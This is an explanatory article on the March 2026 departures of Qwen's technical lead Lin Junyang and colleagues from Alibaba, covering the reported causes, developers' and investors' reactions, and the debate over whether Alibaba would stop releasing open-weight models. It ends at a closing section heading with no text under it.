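# How Investors and Open-Source Developers Reacted to the Qwen Leadership Departures of March 2026

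## Who left Qwen in March 2026, and why outsiders noticed

Early on 4 March 2026, Beijing time, Lin Junyang posted on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Lin was the technical lead of Qwen, a family of AI models from the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. Several colleagues left around the same time. Alibaba's shares fell that day, in a Hong Kong market already dropping over the Iran war. Developers abroad posted tributes, and some observers feared that Alibaba would stop letting outsiders download its models.

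### What Qwen is

Qwen is the name of both a family of AI models and the Alibaba team that builds them. The best-known are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose and code. Others work with images or speech. Alibaba launched the family in April 2023 as Tongyi Qianwen, according to *In Profile* (2026), a portrait of Lin in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. In March 2026 the team belonged to Tongyi Lab, which was part of Alibaba Cloud under Zhou Jingren, the division's chief technology officer. Alibaba also uses the name for a consumer chatbot, the Qwen app, launched in November 2025.

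Training a model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the output is good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Many companies keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Alibaba has instead published the weights of hundreds of Qwen models for anyone to download, which makes them "open weights" models. The page for one of the March models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, includes the weights and the configuration files needed to run them.

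Journalists and developers often loosely call such models "open source". The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also requires the code and a detailed description of the training data, though not the data itself. PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI* classes Qwen as open-weight. Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI* explains that users can run and customise an open-weight model but cannot fully inspect or reproduce it.

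That is enough for most developers, who can run the model on their own machines, train it further for a special purpose, and avoid paying its maker for every request. The small models released in March 2026 came under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use without fees (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.5 small models*, 2026). Qwen also came in unusually many sizes. *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026), a developer's blog post from the day of Lin's announcement, lists eight models in the Qwen3.5 generation alone. The largest takes up 807 gigabytes, and the one with 2 billion parameters takes up 4.57, or 1.27 after compression. Willison found the 2-billion-parameter model notably effective for its size. The Chinese technology outlet LatePost reported that firms including Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, train their products on top of Qwen, and that many Chinese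 robotics companies start from Qwen's models for text and images.

A downloaded copy of a Qwen model keeps working whatever Alibaba does, but the next version depends on Alibaba's staff training it and the company releasing it. The departures therefore mattered even to programmers who had never bought anything from Alibaba.

It is hard to tell from the published figures how many such programmers there were. The Reuters reporters Pan and Chen wrote that Qwen had released more than 400 open models since 2023 and had more than 1 billion downloads. Other download counts from the same weeks are lower. VentureBeat's *Did Alibaba just kneecap its powerful Qwen AI team* (2026) gives over 600 million, and the newsletter Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) gives 700 million on Hugging Face by January. The counts may cover different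 dates or download sites, but none of these accounts explains the gap.

Qwen leads its rivals whichever total is right. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) reported that others had made over 200,000 derivative models by altering Qwen models, against somewhat more than 2,000 for its Chinese rival DeepSeek. But downloads do not measure use, and Lu also noted that Qwen was missing from the top five in mid-February on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter's ranking does not count the use of models that people run on their own computers.

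### From 2 to 4 March

Lin left at the end of a release cycle. The team had published the largest Qwen3.5 model on 17 February and followed it with smaller ones. On the evening of 2 March it released the last four, which had 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and were designed for devices such as smartphones. Elon Musk commented "Impressive intelligence density" on X.

Lin handed in his resignation on the afternoon of 3 March, according to unnamed people who spoke to LatePost. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026) carries LatePost's report in English, and TechNode repeated the account. Another Chinese outlet, 36Kr, confirmed the date in its own reporting, which KrASIA adapted into English as *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* (2026). A small group on the team heard the news first.

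Lin's public post followed at 00:11 on 4 March. Some accounts give the date as 3 March because it was still that day in Europe and America. By four in the morning the post had more than 5,000 likes and 700 comments. Around midday Tongyi Lab called an emergency staff meeting, at which Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, took questions. At about two in the afternoon Lin wrote to his WeChat contacts that his "Qwen brothers" should keep working as planned. He did not say whether he would come back.

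It was unclear all that day whether Lin was leaving Alibaba or only giving up his post. City News Service's *Tech Chief of Alibaba's Qwen Team Abruptly Steps Down* (2026) left the question open, and 36Kr reported that senior managers were still talking to him. Willison thought the company might still keep some of the people who had resigned. Wu ended the doubt about Lin by accepting his resignation in a letter to staff dated 5 March. Caixin gives 7 March as Lin's last day. It also says he completed the formalities by 3 March, but 36Kr reported that he and the company had not settled the details a day later. Wu's letter fits 36Kr's account better.

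### The people who left

Several outlets reported three departures, but their lists differed. Pan and Chen counted senior Qwen staff who had left since the start of 2026: Lin, Yu Bowen and Hui Binyuan. VentureBeat counted those who said goodbye on X: Lin, Hui and Kaixin Li.

Yu led post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model answers and acts. The exact date he left is uncertain by a day or two. *Qwen AI Head Quits* (Zhang, 2026), from the Chinese financial news service Yicai, put his exit on 2 March. Pan and Chen, citing LatePost, and Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) put it on Wednesday 4 March. Two days later, Lu reported for Yicai that Yu had announced his departure on the day Lin resigned, so 2 March looks like a mistake. By 12 March Yu had a new job at Alibaba's competitor ByteDance, according to Tech Buzz China's *YU Bowen (郁博文)* (2026).

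Hui ran the work on Qwen's coding models, and a 2025 version of his web page described his goal as building "autonomous coding models". Reuters, Caixin, Yicai and LatePost all report that he left in January, and Tech Buzz China's *HUI Binyuan (惠彬原)* (2026) has him at Meta from that month. After Lin's post, Hui wrote "bye qwen, me too" (Zhang and Xing, 2026, *Qwen Core Team Resigns*), which readers on X mistook for a new resignation.

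Li is the least senior of the four. VentureBeat calls him an intern, while 36Kr, like Zhang and Xing, calls him a core contributor to Qwen3.5 and to the team's vision and coding models. Both can be true, since one describes his employment and the other his work. He left in March. *Shockwaves at Alibaba Qwen* (Vonng, 2026), a blog post that reproduces many of the messages on X, includes Li's remark that Qwen could have had a base in Singapore thanks to Lin, and that with Lin gone he had no reason to stay.

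Lin, Yu and Li are the three confirmed departures in early March. 36Kr also reported that younger researchers resigned on the same day, but it gave no names or number, and the English versions of its report use both "many" and "several". The core team of slightly more than 100 therefore lost more than three people, but the total is unknown.

### What people said had caused it

Lin gave no public reason at the time. Most English-language coverage draws on LatePost and 36Kr, which relied largely on unnamed sources, so the number of articles repeating an explanation is weak evidence for it.

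The best-supported part of the account is a reorganisation. Under Lin, the Qwen team handled nearly every stage of model development itself, with its own staff for pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data), post-training and, since mid-2025, computing infrastructure. It worked on text, images, speech and code. Tongyi Lab planned to divide the team by function and, according to 36Kr, merge the resulting groups with others in the lab, including those behind the Wanxiang image and video models and the Bailing speech models, which would have left Lin managing less. Lin had argued for a year that these functions should work more closely together, and in 2025 the Qwen team had proposed a merger with the Wanxiang group, without success.

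A company source also described a restructuring to Caixin, and executives at the staff meeting defended it as an expansion rather than denying it, so the plan was real. It is an inference that the plan drove Lin out. LatePost itself wrote only that his decision "likely has something to do with" it.

Zhou Hao's arrival probably made matters worse. A former Google DeepMind researcher, he took over Yu's duties and reported directly to Zhou Jingren. Willison had the impression that Zhou Hao now ran all of Qwen, but said he had not confirmed it; according to 36Kr, Zhou Hao's formal role was still under discussion. One anonymous insider told Lu that Alibaba had set Lin to compete with another internal team, led by the AI scholar Steven Hoi, and that Zhou Hao could be the next competitor. This is thin evidence, though LatePost independently described several teams in the lab doing overlapping work.

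Team members also complained about a lack of resources. They told 36Kr that a long-standing shortage of computing power had slowed their work. At the meeting, staff asked why outside customers could easily buy computing capacity from Alibaba Cloud when Alibaba's own researchers didn't have enough. Zhou Jingren conceded that the team was working under tight limits. ByteDance's equivalent group reportedly had close to 2,000 people. Unlike the stories of rivalry, this complaint was acknowledged in substance by a named executive, but a long-standing shortage does not explain why Lin resigned that week.

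Qwen was also under commercial pressure. Giving a model away makes it harder to charge for the same model through an API, and LatePost reported that people inside Alibaba had raised this concern about Qwen. It also reported that some executives regarded Qwen3.5 as a "half-finished product". Alibaba was behind in the markets that the models were meant to help it win. Lu cites figures from the research firm IDC that gave ByteDance's cloud business 49.2 percent of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, and Alibaba 27 percent. Zhang reports that the Qwen app peaked at 73.5 million daily users over the Lunar New Year holiday, about half the figure for ByteDance's Doubao. The commercial pressure is well documented, but no source ties it to a specific demand that Lin refused.

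It is unclear whether Lin left by choice. Chen Cheng, a colleague who had worked with him on the 2 March release, wrote to him on X, "I know leaving wasn't your choice." But 36Kr confirmed that Lin had submitted the resignation himself. Both accounts could be true if Lin resigned because he was offered a smaller role, but nobody with direct knowledge has said so on the record.

### Lin's two roles

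Staff changes like these are common at Chinese technology companies and seldom make news abroad. Zhou Chang, an earlier technical head of Alibaba's large models, left for ByteDance in 2024. Lin's exit drew more attention because one of his two jobs was visible to people outside China.

Lin joined Alibaba's research academy in 2019 with a master's degree in linguistics from Peking University. He worked on language technology for search and recommendation before taking charge of the Qwen project. In 2025, at 32, he became the youngest employee to reach P10, one of the company's highest technical ranks. Team members credited his leadership for the results they achieved with fewer resources than competitors had.

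Lin's second job was to speak for Qwen in English on X, where AI developers talk to one another. He announced models, thanked people who praised them and advertised vacancies; he was still recruiting for the coding team in the last week of February. He also worked directly with the foreign companies that offered Qwen to their customers. Yuchen Jin, co-founder of the American firm Hyperbolic Labs, recalled that during one joint launch Lin and his team were still online at six in the morning, Beijing time. Recode China AI called him "the face of Qwen", and VentureBeat described him as the main bridge between Chinese engineers and Western open-source developers. That reputation has since helped him raise money. The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* reports that investors backed his start-up, Pragmatik Labs, before it had a product. By November 2026 it was valued at $5 billion,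 according to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026).

Lin announced Qwen's open models, but accounts differ on who was responsible for the decision to make them open. Willison regarded Lin as key to the release of Qwen's weights from 2024 onwards, and former members of Alibaba's model team told 36Kr that Lin and Zhou Chang had pushed the policy through. Insiders who spoke to Caixin credited the strategy to Zhou Jingren, who stayed.

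## Why developers called the departures a serious loss

The most widely shared tributes came mostly from people who had worked with Lin. Wenting Zhao, a research scientist on the Qwen team, called the resignation "the end of an era". Yuchen Jin of Hyperbolic Labs used almost the same phrase on X. The news site Parameter reports that Tiezhen Wang of Hugging Face described the departure as "an immense loss" for Alibaba's AI ambitions.

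Jin and Wang both worked for companies that need other people to publish good models. Hyperbolic rents out computing power and runs open models on its own servers, so customers can use them without buying the hardware. Hugging Face hosts the model files. Wang, who has since left, said in a later interview, AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosystem and the future of AI bootstrapping*, that he had helped researchers in China and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region put their models on the site and get them noticed. He also said that Qwen was becoming the default choice for researchers and had largely replaced Meta's Llama models in that role. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face report that called Qwen "one of the largest foundations of the open AI ecosystem". Both companies carry models from many laboratories and could have survived without Qwen, but they would have lost one of their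 most popular offerings.

### The size of the response

Lin's post on X reached 5,000 likes in less than four hours. LatePost, as translated by Geopolitechs, reported that most of the comments thanked the Qwen team and the people who build open models. It was the working day in New York and California, while most of China was asleep, and the Chinese government blocks X on the mainland. The count is therefore decent evidence that many people abroad knew who Lin was and cared that he had left.

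Likes are poor evidence of what developers thought, since a like takes a second and could mean gratitude, sympathy or alarm about the next model. Votes on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, are just as ambiguous. A thread there about Willison's blog post collected 624 points (roughly, readers' votes) in 14 hours. By comparison, VentureBeat reported that more than 90,000 businesses used Qwen through Alibaba Cloud or DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app. It wrote that the departures had created a "crisis of confidence" for these businesses, but did not quote any of them.

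The posts are more informative than the totals. They mix three claims: that Lin's technical judgement would be hard to replace, that he connected the team to developers elsewhere, and that more of the team would leave after him. Each could be true without the others, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

### Lin's technical judgement

Willison thought it would be "a real tragedy" if the team disbanded, because it kept finding ways to get good results out of smaller and smaller models. He was judging as a user who had tried three of the small ones, and he hoped that Qwen3.5 would not turn out to be the team's "swan song". He said everything was "still very much up in the air" and did not claim that the team was disbanding.

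The design of those models helps explain his praise. A standard language model compares each new piece of text with every earlier piece, a step called full attention, so the work grows quickly as the text gets longer. Linear attention needs less computation because it keeps a running summary of fixed size instead, but it can lose detail. According to VentureBeat, the small Qwen3.5 models use three parts linear attention to one part full attention. They can take in about 262,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) at once and still run on an ordinary laptop. Lin had long argued for designing models around the available hardware in this way to cope with a shortage of computing power.

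Someone had to decide that this trade was worth making, and it may have drawbacks. On Hacker News, one user of a larger Qwen3.5 model complained that it would start ignoring instructions halfway through a job because doing so was "simpler". Another blamed the three-to-one mix. A third replied that nobody could diagnose the problem from the outside, and that the training was a likelier cause. Technical judgement means choosing well among options like these without enough processors to try them all, and a team could plausibly suffer from losing it.

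The tributes cannot establish how much of the judgement was Lin's. His colleagues credited his leadership, and Chen Cheng wrote that she couldn't "imagine Qwen without you". An AI executive at ByteDance told 36Kr that he was "at least a USD 100 million talent", which KrASIA labels a personal opinion. Investors later valued his start-up at far more, though that valuation is for a company and its prospects. But more than a hundred people worked on the core team. People close to Lin told LatePost that he thought a team leader's most important job was to recruit people better than himself, and that leaders should not imagine they can do everything. If he followed those principles, a good part of the expertise remained at Qwen on 5 March.

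According to unverified accounts that VentureBeat took from X, executives made a similar argument at the staff meeting, saying that a project involving hundreds of people could no longer depend on "one person's brain". This was an argument for the reorganisation, but it also implies that the project had depended on one person, which partly supports the developers who called the departures a serious loss.

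Critics also doubted the replacement, Zhou Hao. Xinyu Yang, a researcher at DeepSeek, complained that Alibaba had replaced an excellent leader with a "non-core" person from Google's Gemini team, and predicted that "the innovation curve" would flatten. Yang works for a competitor, and the description looks unfair to Zhou. According to Geopolitechs' summary of his LinkedIn profile, Zhou led the Gemini 3.0 work on multi-step reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error over a series of actions. That work is close to the post-training job he was taking over from Yu Bowen. It is less clear that the experience prepared him to decide what a whole family of models should look like, but 36Kr had not established that anyone had asked him to.

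Qwen's lead was already shrinking before the departures, which weakens the claim that its people were irreplaceable. Recode China AI noted that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai had been challenging Qwen on public rankings for six months, and that Qwen3.5-Plus was not the best open model available. Qwen's advantage was clearer among small models, but it did not last there either. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who follows open models closely, wrote in podcast notes carried by PodRocket that Google's Gemma 4 models tied with or beat Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models of the same size. Lambert had nonetheless praised Lin's time at Qwen as a "legendary run".

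I would not read too much into Gemma, though.

Lambert's notes cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Google has roughly a quarter of the available computing power, far more than any Chinese laboratory. Google's success with Gemma 4 shows that a very rich company could match Qwen's small models. But Lin was praised because his team had built them without being rich, and Gemma 4 doesn't show whether Alibaba could find someone else to do that.

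### The link to developers abroad

As an example of what would be lost, Jin cited the joint launch of Qwen3-Next, which had kept Lin and his team online until morning. One Hacker News user explained that the model was a trial run for the design Qwen3.5 later used. Software written for older designs often cannot run a new one without changes, and the people who built the model are the ones who know what to change. A hosting company that can reach them on launch night can start selling access the next day.

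Others made the same point more broadly. Martin Ziqiao Ma, in a summary of posts that Vonng reproduces, said that Qwen had been a bridge between the leading laboratories and the community outside them, and that the bridge might now break. Unsloth AI, which publishes compressed versions of open models, thanked the team for its contributions. Vonng, a developer himself, wrote that a project like Qwen needs "a living bridge to global developers" as well as model files. (The summary was compiled with help from two chatbots, so its paraphrases deserve less trust than the posts quoted in full.)

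This is the best-supported of the three claims, because the people making it had dealt with Qwen directly. Jin knew firsthand that Lin answered messages at dawn. The claim is also the narrowest of the three. Jin said that Lin "and his team" were online, so other people at Qwen knew how to do this work, and some of them presumably still had Hyperbolic's contact details. Hugging Face also did much of the reaching out itself. Wang told AI Proem that he was often the first to leave a message on a newly published project, offering to collaborate.

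Users also fix many problems themselves. In the Hacker News thread, one user found that Qwen3.5 failed when it tried to use outside tools, and fixed the fault with a replacement settings file that someone had posted on Hugging Face. Another advised people to update, because some early compressed versions had similar faults. These fixes did not require Lin, but his own contribution was harder to hand over, because foreign developers knew him by name and he had enough authority inside Alibaba to get things done for them.

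### Whether others would follow

Chujie Zheng, a member of the Qwen team, wrote "Qwen is nothing without its people," and colleagues repeated the line. It adapts a slogan that OpenAI employees posted in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Readers who knew that history could take the Qwen version as a warning as well as a tribute. But posting the line didn't commit anyone to resigning, and there is no sign that Qwen's staff organised a similar threat to leave.

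The fear of further exits had some basis, since Qwen had already lost three senior people by early March. Recode China AI wrote that Lin "may not be the last" and described the departures as the third wave to hit Alibaba's AI researchers. In the first, in 2022, the company's research academy laid off about 30 percent of its staff and lost several leading scientists. A second group, including Zhou Chang, left as competition for AI researchers grew. LatePost reported that one colleague "broke down in tears" at the news of Lin's resignation. It also reported that investors and large companies had already been approaching Lin, some with job offers and others hoping he would start a company.

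Publishing models may make it easier for competitors to hire away the team that built them. Speaking to AI Proem about open models in general, Wang argued that engineers like working on them because the public can see who did what. Engineers can take that reputation to a new employer, whereas those on a secret project may have little to show. This visibility helps a company like Alibaba recruit, but it also lets competitors identify which of its engineers to approach.

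The earlier waves of departures, however, give a reason to doubt that a team of this size falls apart when its leader goes. Qwen became famous after the first wave and kept growing after the second, when Lin replaced the departing technical head. The comparison is imperfect, since Lin was an experienced insider when he took over, and in 2026 the heads of post-training and coding left within about two months of each other. In early March, Lin had also not announced a company or new job that colleagues could follow him to.

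### A forecast of six months to a year

Most people who mourned the departures made no prediction that anyone could check. An investor did, telling 36Kr that if "this group" really left, Qwen could be delayed "by at least six months to a year" while Alibaba rebuilt and retrained the team, according to KrASIA's translation. The article does not name the investor or say whether they owned Alibaba shares, backed a competitor or hoped to back Lin.

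Counting from 4 March 2026, the delay would have lasted until at least early September, and perhaps until March 2027. On the simplest reading, that Qwen would have no important new model for six months, the forecast was wrong. On 3 August, Nusca (2026) reported in Fortune's technology newsletter that Alibaba had announced its latest Qwen model beat Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Willison had feared that Qwen3.5 would be a swan song, but he later wrote about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another open-weight model and an early preview of the design for Qwen4.

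The investor could fairly object to that test. A delay is measured against what would have happened otherwise, and Alibaba had published no schedule. The models released in the spring probably drew on work Lin's team had already done, so they are weak evidence of how the team managed without him. The forecast was also conditional, and "this group" might mean either the three people confirmed to have left in early March or most of the core team. The condition was clearly met only if it meant those three. The release of a new flagship model after five months does show that the departures didn't stop Qwen's progress for half a year, which was the worst version of the forecast. But the model might have been better, or have arrived in June, if Lin had stayed.

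### People who only used the models

Nearly everyone quoted so far had a tie to Lin or to Qwen. Zhao, Zheng and Chen were colleagues, Jin was a business partner, and Wang's job was to help teams like Lin's. They were well placed to describe Lin's work, but less able to say what his absence would mean for a programmer who had downloaded a model and never heard of him. People who felt nothing about the resignation also had no reason to post, so the "overwhelmingly one-sided" reaction described in the Vonng summary is unsurprising.

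The Hacker News thread comes closer to the views of ordinary users, although its readers are still unusually keen on technology. Some mourned the departures. The first commenter began, "I really hope this doesn't hinder development too much," and then spent a paragraph on how well Qwen3.5 wrote code. Most of the discussion was likewise about using the models. People compared speeds on their own machines, asked which version to install and argued over whether an older Qwen coding model was better. One enjoyed experimenting with the new model but would not use it for serious projects. Someone also asked why no American laboratory had hired the researchers, which led to a long discussion of American immigration policy and life in China.

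Developers' downloaded copies of Qwen still worked, so they had no decision to make in March. Lin's resignation would affect them only if the next model was worse, late, or not available to download. One commenter already wrote as if there would be no more Qwen models to download. After thanking Lin and the team, they listed earlier open model families that had faded, including WizardLM, Yi and Llama, and added, "now we lost Qwen".

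## Why some expected Alibaba to stop releasing its model weights

The commenter who wrote "now we lost Qwen" assumed there would be no more Qwen models to download. Journalists and analysts were more careful in the first days of March, and their fears differed.

VentureBeat gave the strongest warning. It wrote that many companies had adopted Qwen as a "third way", about as good as a private American model but with weights they could inspect and run themselves. It said Alibaba might now sell these companies its next flagships, such as the rumoured Qwen3.5-Max, only through a paid API. It advised readers who valued Qwen's open models to "download and preserve the models now, while you still can."

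Saving a copy of the weights deals with only a small part of the risk. The Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable for users who keep to its terms, but a saved model becomes outdated. A company with a product built on Qwen3.5 would soon be competing with products built on newer models. It would then have to pay Alibaba for access to newer Qwen models, repeat its own training on another family of models, or fall behind.

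Recode China AI thought Alibaba would "almost certainly invest less in open-source efforts", though it did not expect the company to close its models immediately. It also expected the effects to spread to other Chinese laboratories, because they follow Alibaba's lead.

The unnamed analysts in Zhang's report for Yicai described a contradiction between Qwen's technical approach and its commercial goals. They said openness had won Qwen many followers but limited what Alibaba could earn directly through its API. They made no forecast, and a reader could agree with them and still think openness was worthwhile for Alibaba.

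### The case for keeping the weights private

Once a company publishes a model's weights, other companies can sell access to the model. A host such as Hyperbolic Labs can do this with a Qwen model released under Apache 2.0 without paying Alibaba. Customers with enough hardware can also run the model themselves instead of paying a provider. Alibaba therefore competes on price with companies that didn't pay to train the model.

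Alibaba may have tolerated giving its models away while Qwen was small. Recode China AI points out that the original model, Tongyi Qianwen, was closed and the open models began as a side project. It guesses that Alibaba used to judge the team by downloads and derivative models. By 2026 the company wanted Qwen to help it sell to businesses and attract consumers, and a team with those targets has less reason to give away its best work.

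VentureBeat based a similar argument on Alibaba's plans for consumer products. The company had set up a business group that combined its model laboratories with the teams making devices such as AI glasses and rings, and VentureBeat expected managers to judge Qwen by its daily users. This is a weaker reason to close the models than lost API fees, because someone who chats with the Qwen app on a phone will not download an 807-gigabyte model instead. A competitor could build a rival app on the published weights, but Qwen's main rival in that market, ByteDance, has its own models.

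Alibaba's consumer ambitions could also hurt the open models by using up staff and computing power. Recode China AI reported that Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan promoting the Qwen app over the Lunar New Year, and predicted that answering the new users' questions would take computing power away from research. According to KrASIA, Alibaba's model team was small for a group trying both to build a leading flagship model and to stay ahead in open models. If resources ran short, managers could cut open releases even if they had never decided to close the models.

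Lin had championed open weights. The last step in the argument was that, with him gone, nobody of similar standing would object when an executive proposed keeping the next model private. VentureBeat reported fears that without his advocacy Qwen would retreat into a "walled garden".

Both publications also cited American precedents. Recode China AI wrote that almost every major American laboratory had drifted towards closed models because it needed to earn back its infrastructure spending. VentureBeat compared Qwen with Meta, which reorganised its AI division after its Llama 4 models disappointed. Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, to lead the work, and its best-known researcher, Yann LeCun, later left. The comparison is reasonable for the reorganisation, but Meta had no cloud business like Alibaba's when it was publishing Llama, so it had no obvious way to profit from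 people running its models.

### The case for giving them away

Alibaba Cloud rents out computers, and customers who run a free model still need computers. A source close to the division told Lu that Alibaba did not think models alone could protect a company from competitors. According to the source, the company expected models to become infrastructure, with most of the money coming from computing power. It saw open releases as a way to build the worldwide influence that such a business needs.

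36Kr's account, in KrASIA's translation, explains how releasing Qwen's weights is supposed to bring customers to Alibaba Cloud. Because Qwen comes in many sizes, a company or university can usually find a version that suits it. Staff try the model for free and build something with it, and some buy related services from Alibaba Cloud when they put the result into regular use. Alibaba also benefited before anyone paid, because early users reported problems with the models and the team used their comments in the next round of training.

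Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), published a month before Lin left, described Alibaba's openness as a strategy for building infrastructure. Alibaba was combining its models, chips, cloud platform and applications into one system. A developer who already knows Qwen is more likely to buy the rest of that system. Hugging Face benefits when companies publish models, so its enthusiasm warrants some skepticism, but its description agrees with what the Alibaba Cloud source told Yicai.

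The weakness of this plan is that the weights run on anyone's computers, so a developer who likes Qwen can rent from Amazon or ByteDance instead of Alibaba. The market shares that Lu cites are discouraging, since ByteDance, which keeps its main models private, had a much larger share of China's AI cloud market than Alibaba. But they do not show that openness failed, because Alibaba's share might have been even lower without it, and the figures exclude customers abroad, where much of Qwen's following is.

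Lu also cited Qwen's absence from the top of OpenRouter's rankings, but this is even weaker evidence for closing the models. The top models that week came from MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and DeepSeek, which all publish weights. Qwen was losing to other open models, so its openness can't have been the reason it ranked lower.

KrASIA concedes that the financial value of open models is hard to measure, and notes that Meta spent billions of dollars on Llama without an obvious return in its accounts. To measure that value, a company has to know which customers would have come anyway. If a robotics firm downloads Qwen and later rents servers from Alibaba, Alibaba's accounts show the rent but not whether the free model was the reason for it.

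### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers help illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a company could earn $100 million a year in access fees by keeping a large model's weights private. If it publishes them, customers who account for 40 percent of those fees move to other hosts or run the model themselves, and the company loses $40 million a year. Suppose also that each business drawn in by the free weights spends $100,000 a year on the company's cloud and would otherwise have bought nothing.

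The company then needs 400 such businesses to break even. If publishing brings in 500, the company gains $50 million in cloud revenue and comes out $10 million ahead. If it brings in 300, the company is $10 million worse off.

The result changes a great deal with the type of model and the competition:

| Case (all figures invented) | Yearly fees if private | Share lost by publishing | Fees lost | New cloud customers needed |
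|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no free rival | $100 million | 40% | $40 million | 400 |
| Large model, similar free rival | $30 million | 40% | $12 million | 120 |
| Small model | $5 million | 80% | $4 million | 40 |

The second row is a version of what Recode China AI called the "wild card". DeepSeek was giving good models away, so a laboratory with a slightly worse model could not charge much for it, and closing the weights would protect very little income. Recode China AI suggested that this competition might be the strongest check on a wider retreat from openness, at least for now. The check depends on DeepSeek continuing to release its models, and it weakens if Alibaba trains a model clearly better than any free one.

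A company loses little revenue by giving away small models, because few people will pay for API access to a model that runs on a laptop they already own. It could therefore sensibly publish its small models and keep its largest one private, without anyone there having changed their mind about openness.

The comparison also depends on profit margins. If a dollar of access fees leaves twice as much profit as a dollar of cloud rental, every number in the last column doubles, and the large model with no free rival needs 800 new customers. If cloud rental leaves twice as much profit instead, the numbers halve. An outsider who doesn't know the margins, or how many customers the free models brought in, cannot work out which policy would be more profitable for Alibaba.

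### Does it matter who left?

Before 4 March, Alibaba already had commercial reasons to stop releasing Qwen's weights. LatePost, in Geopolitechs' translation, reported that the company saw its open-source contributions as a means to succeed in cloud computing and consumer apps. The departures make closure more likely only if the people who left had been preventing it, which is the weakest assumption in the argument.

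The reported dispute was over the reorganisation, which LatePost, 36Kr and Caixin all described. None of them reported that Lin resigned because Alibaba wanted to stop publishing model weights.

Jia Yangqing, a former Alibaba executive who is now a vice-president at Nvidia, said in remarks quoted by Recode China AI that companies find it hard to balance open source and business. Jia's examples were Databricks and Redis Labs, which had managed it, and RethinkDB, a well-liked and technically excellent database that shut down in 2016. Jia thought that if Alibaba had no friction between the two aims, it would be "the exception, not the rule", but called this "pure speculation". The guess is sensible for companies in general, but it is weak evidence about why Lin left.

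Alibaba had also kept publishing models rapidly after Zhou Chang, another advocate of openness, left in 2024. Lin was still there to argue for open releases, so this is imperfect evidence that they would continue without him. But Zhou Jingren was still at Alibaba, and if Caixin's sources were right, he was the person most responsible for the strategy.

Baidu, another large Chinese technology company, kept most of its models private for years, and its chief executive had spoken against open models. In 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Baidu published its Ernie 4.5 series. Hugging Face attributes the change to the prospect of lower costs, more developers and influence over technical standards. Baidu reversed its policy under the same chief executive, which suggests that competition can matter more than the opinions of the people in charge. Competition could also lead Alibaba to close its models,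 even if every advocate of openness stayed at the company.

VentureBeat also took Zhou Hao's arrival from Google DeepMind as a sign of "metric-driven" leadership. His previous job is poor evidence that Alibaba would stop releasing weights, because Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models even though it keeps Gemini's private. Zhou Hao had also come to run post-training, a role that does not include deciding what Alibaba releases.

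The worry about Lin's departure still has some basis. If Alibaba values openness only as a means to other goals, someone has to keep persuading executives that it works, and the return is hard to prove with figures. Lin could point to the praise and the downloads, and he had enough standing for executives to listen. Publishing a model well also takes effort, as the all-night launch with Hyperbolic showed. Without a senior person who cares about that work, Alibaba could give it lower priority.

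This makes Recode China AI's forecast of a gradual decline more plausible than the harsher forecast of an abrupt end. Recode's argument rests mostly on Alibaba's new commercial targets, so it would have been nearly as strong if Lin had stayed. Alibaba could also publish less and still keep Eddie Wu's 5 March promise to continue the open-source strategy.

### What a retreat would look like

Alibaba could retreat from openness in at least four ways, and they would hurt different people.

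The most clear-cut way for Alibaba to stop would be to publish no weights for any new Qwen model. Everyone who runs Qwen on their own machines would be stuck with the old models. This would be easy to spot if observers looked at the whole Qwen family. Alibaba had already kept some of its strongest models API-only before March, so one more private flagship, such as the Qwen3.5-Max that VentureBeat worried about, would not by itself be a change of policy.

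If Alibaba published only small models, most hobbyists would be content, but hosting companies and businesses that want a powerful model on their own servers would lose out. Comparing the largest model Alibaba publishes with the best one it sells would help show whether it is holding back its stronger models, because published models could get larger with each generation and still fall further behind the private ones.

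A delay in releasing the weights would be harder to judge. Alibaba could sell a new model through its API for some months and release the weights once competitors had caught up, keeping the most valuable fees and still calling itself open. A single long gap between the API launch and the weight release might only mean that the files weren't ready, but a gap that lengthened over several releases would look deliberate.

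Alibaba could also publish the weights under stricter licences that, for example, require large companies or hosts to pay. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0*, on a release from later in 2026, describes how such a licence can be combined with free small models. Developers start with a free model. If they later need the much larger Max model and pass a $50 million threshold, they must use Alibaba's API, at $2 per million input tokens, or negotiate a deal. Alibaba thus keeps the new customers that free weights bring in and recovers some of the fees it would otherwise have lost.

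Recode China AI's forecast of lower investment could come true without any of these changes. Alibaba might keep releasing models of every size, promptly and under Apache 2.0, but put less work into them. Outsiders cannot see how much it spends on open models, so they would have to judge by how many it releases and how well they compare with other free models. Fewer or weaker models might also have other causes, such as the departure of the people who made the earlier ones good.

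## Alibaba's reply and the case that Qwen would carry on

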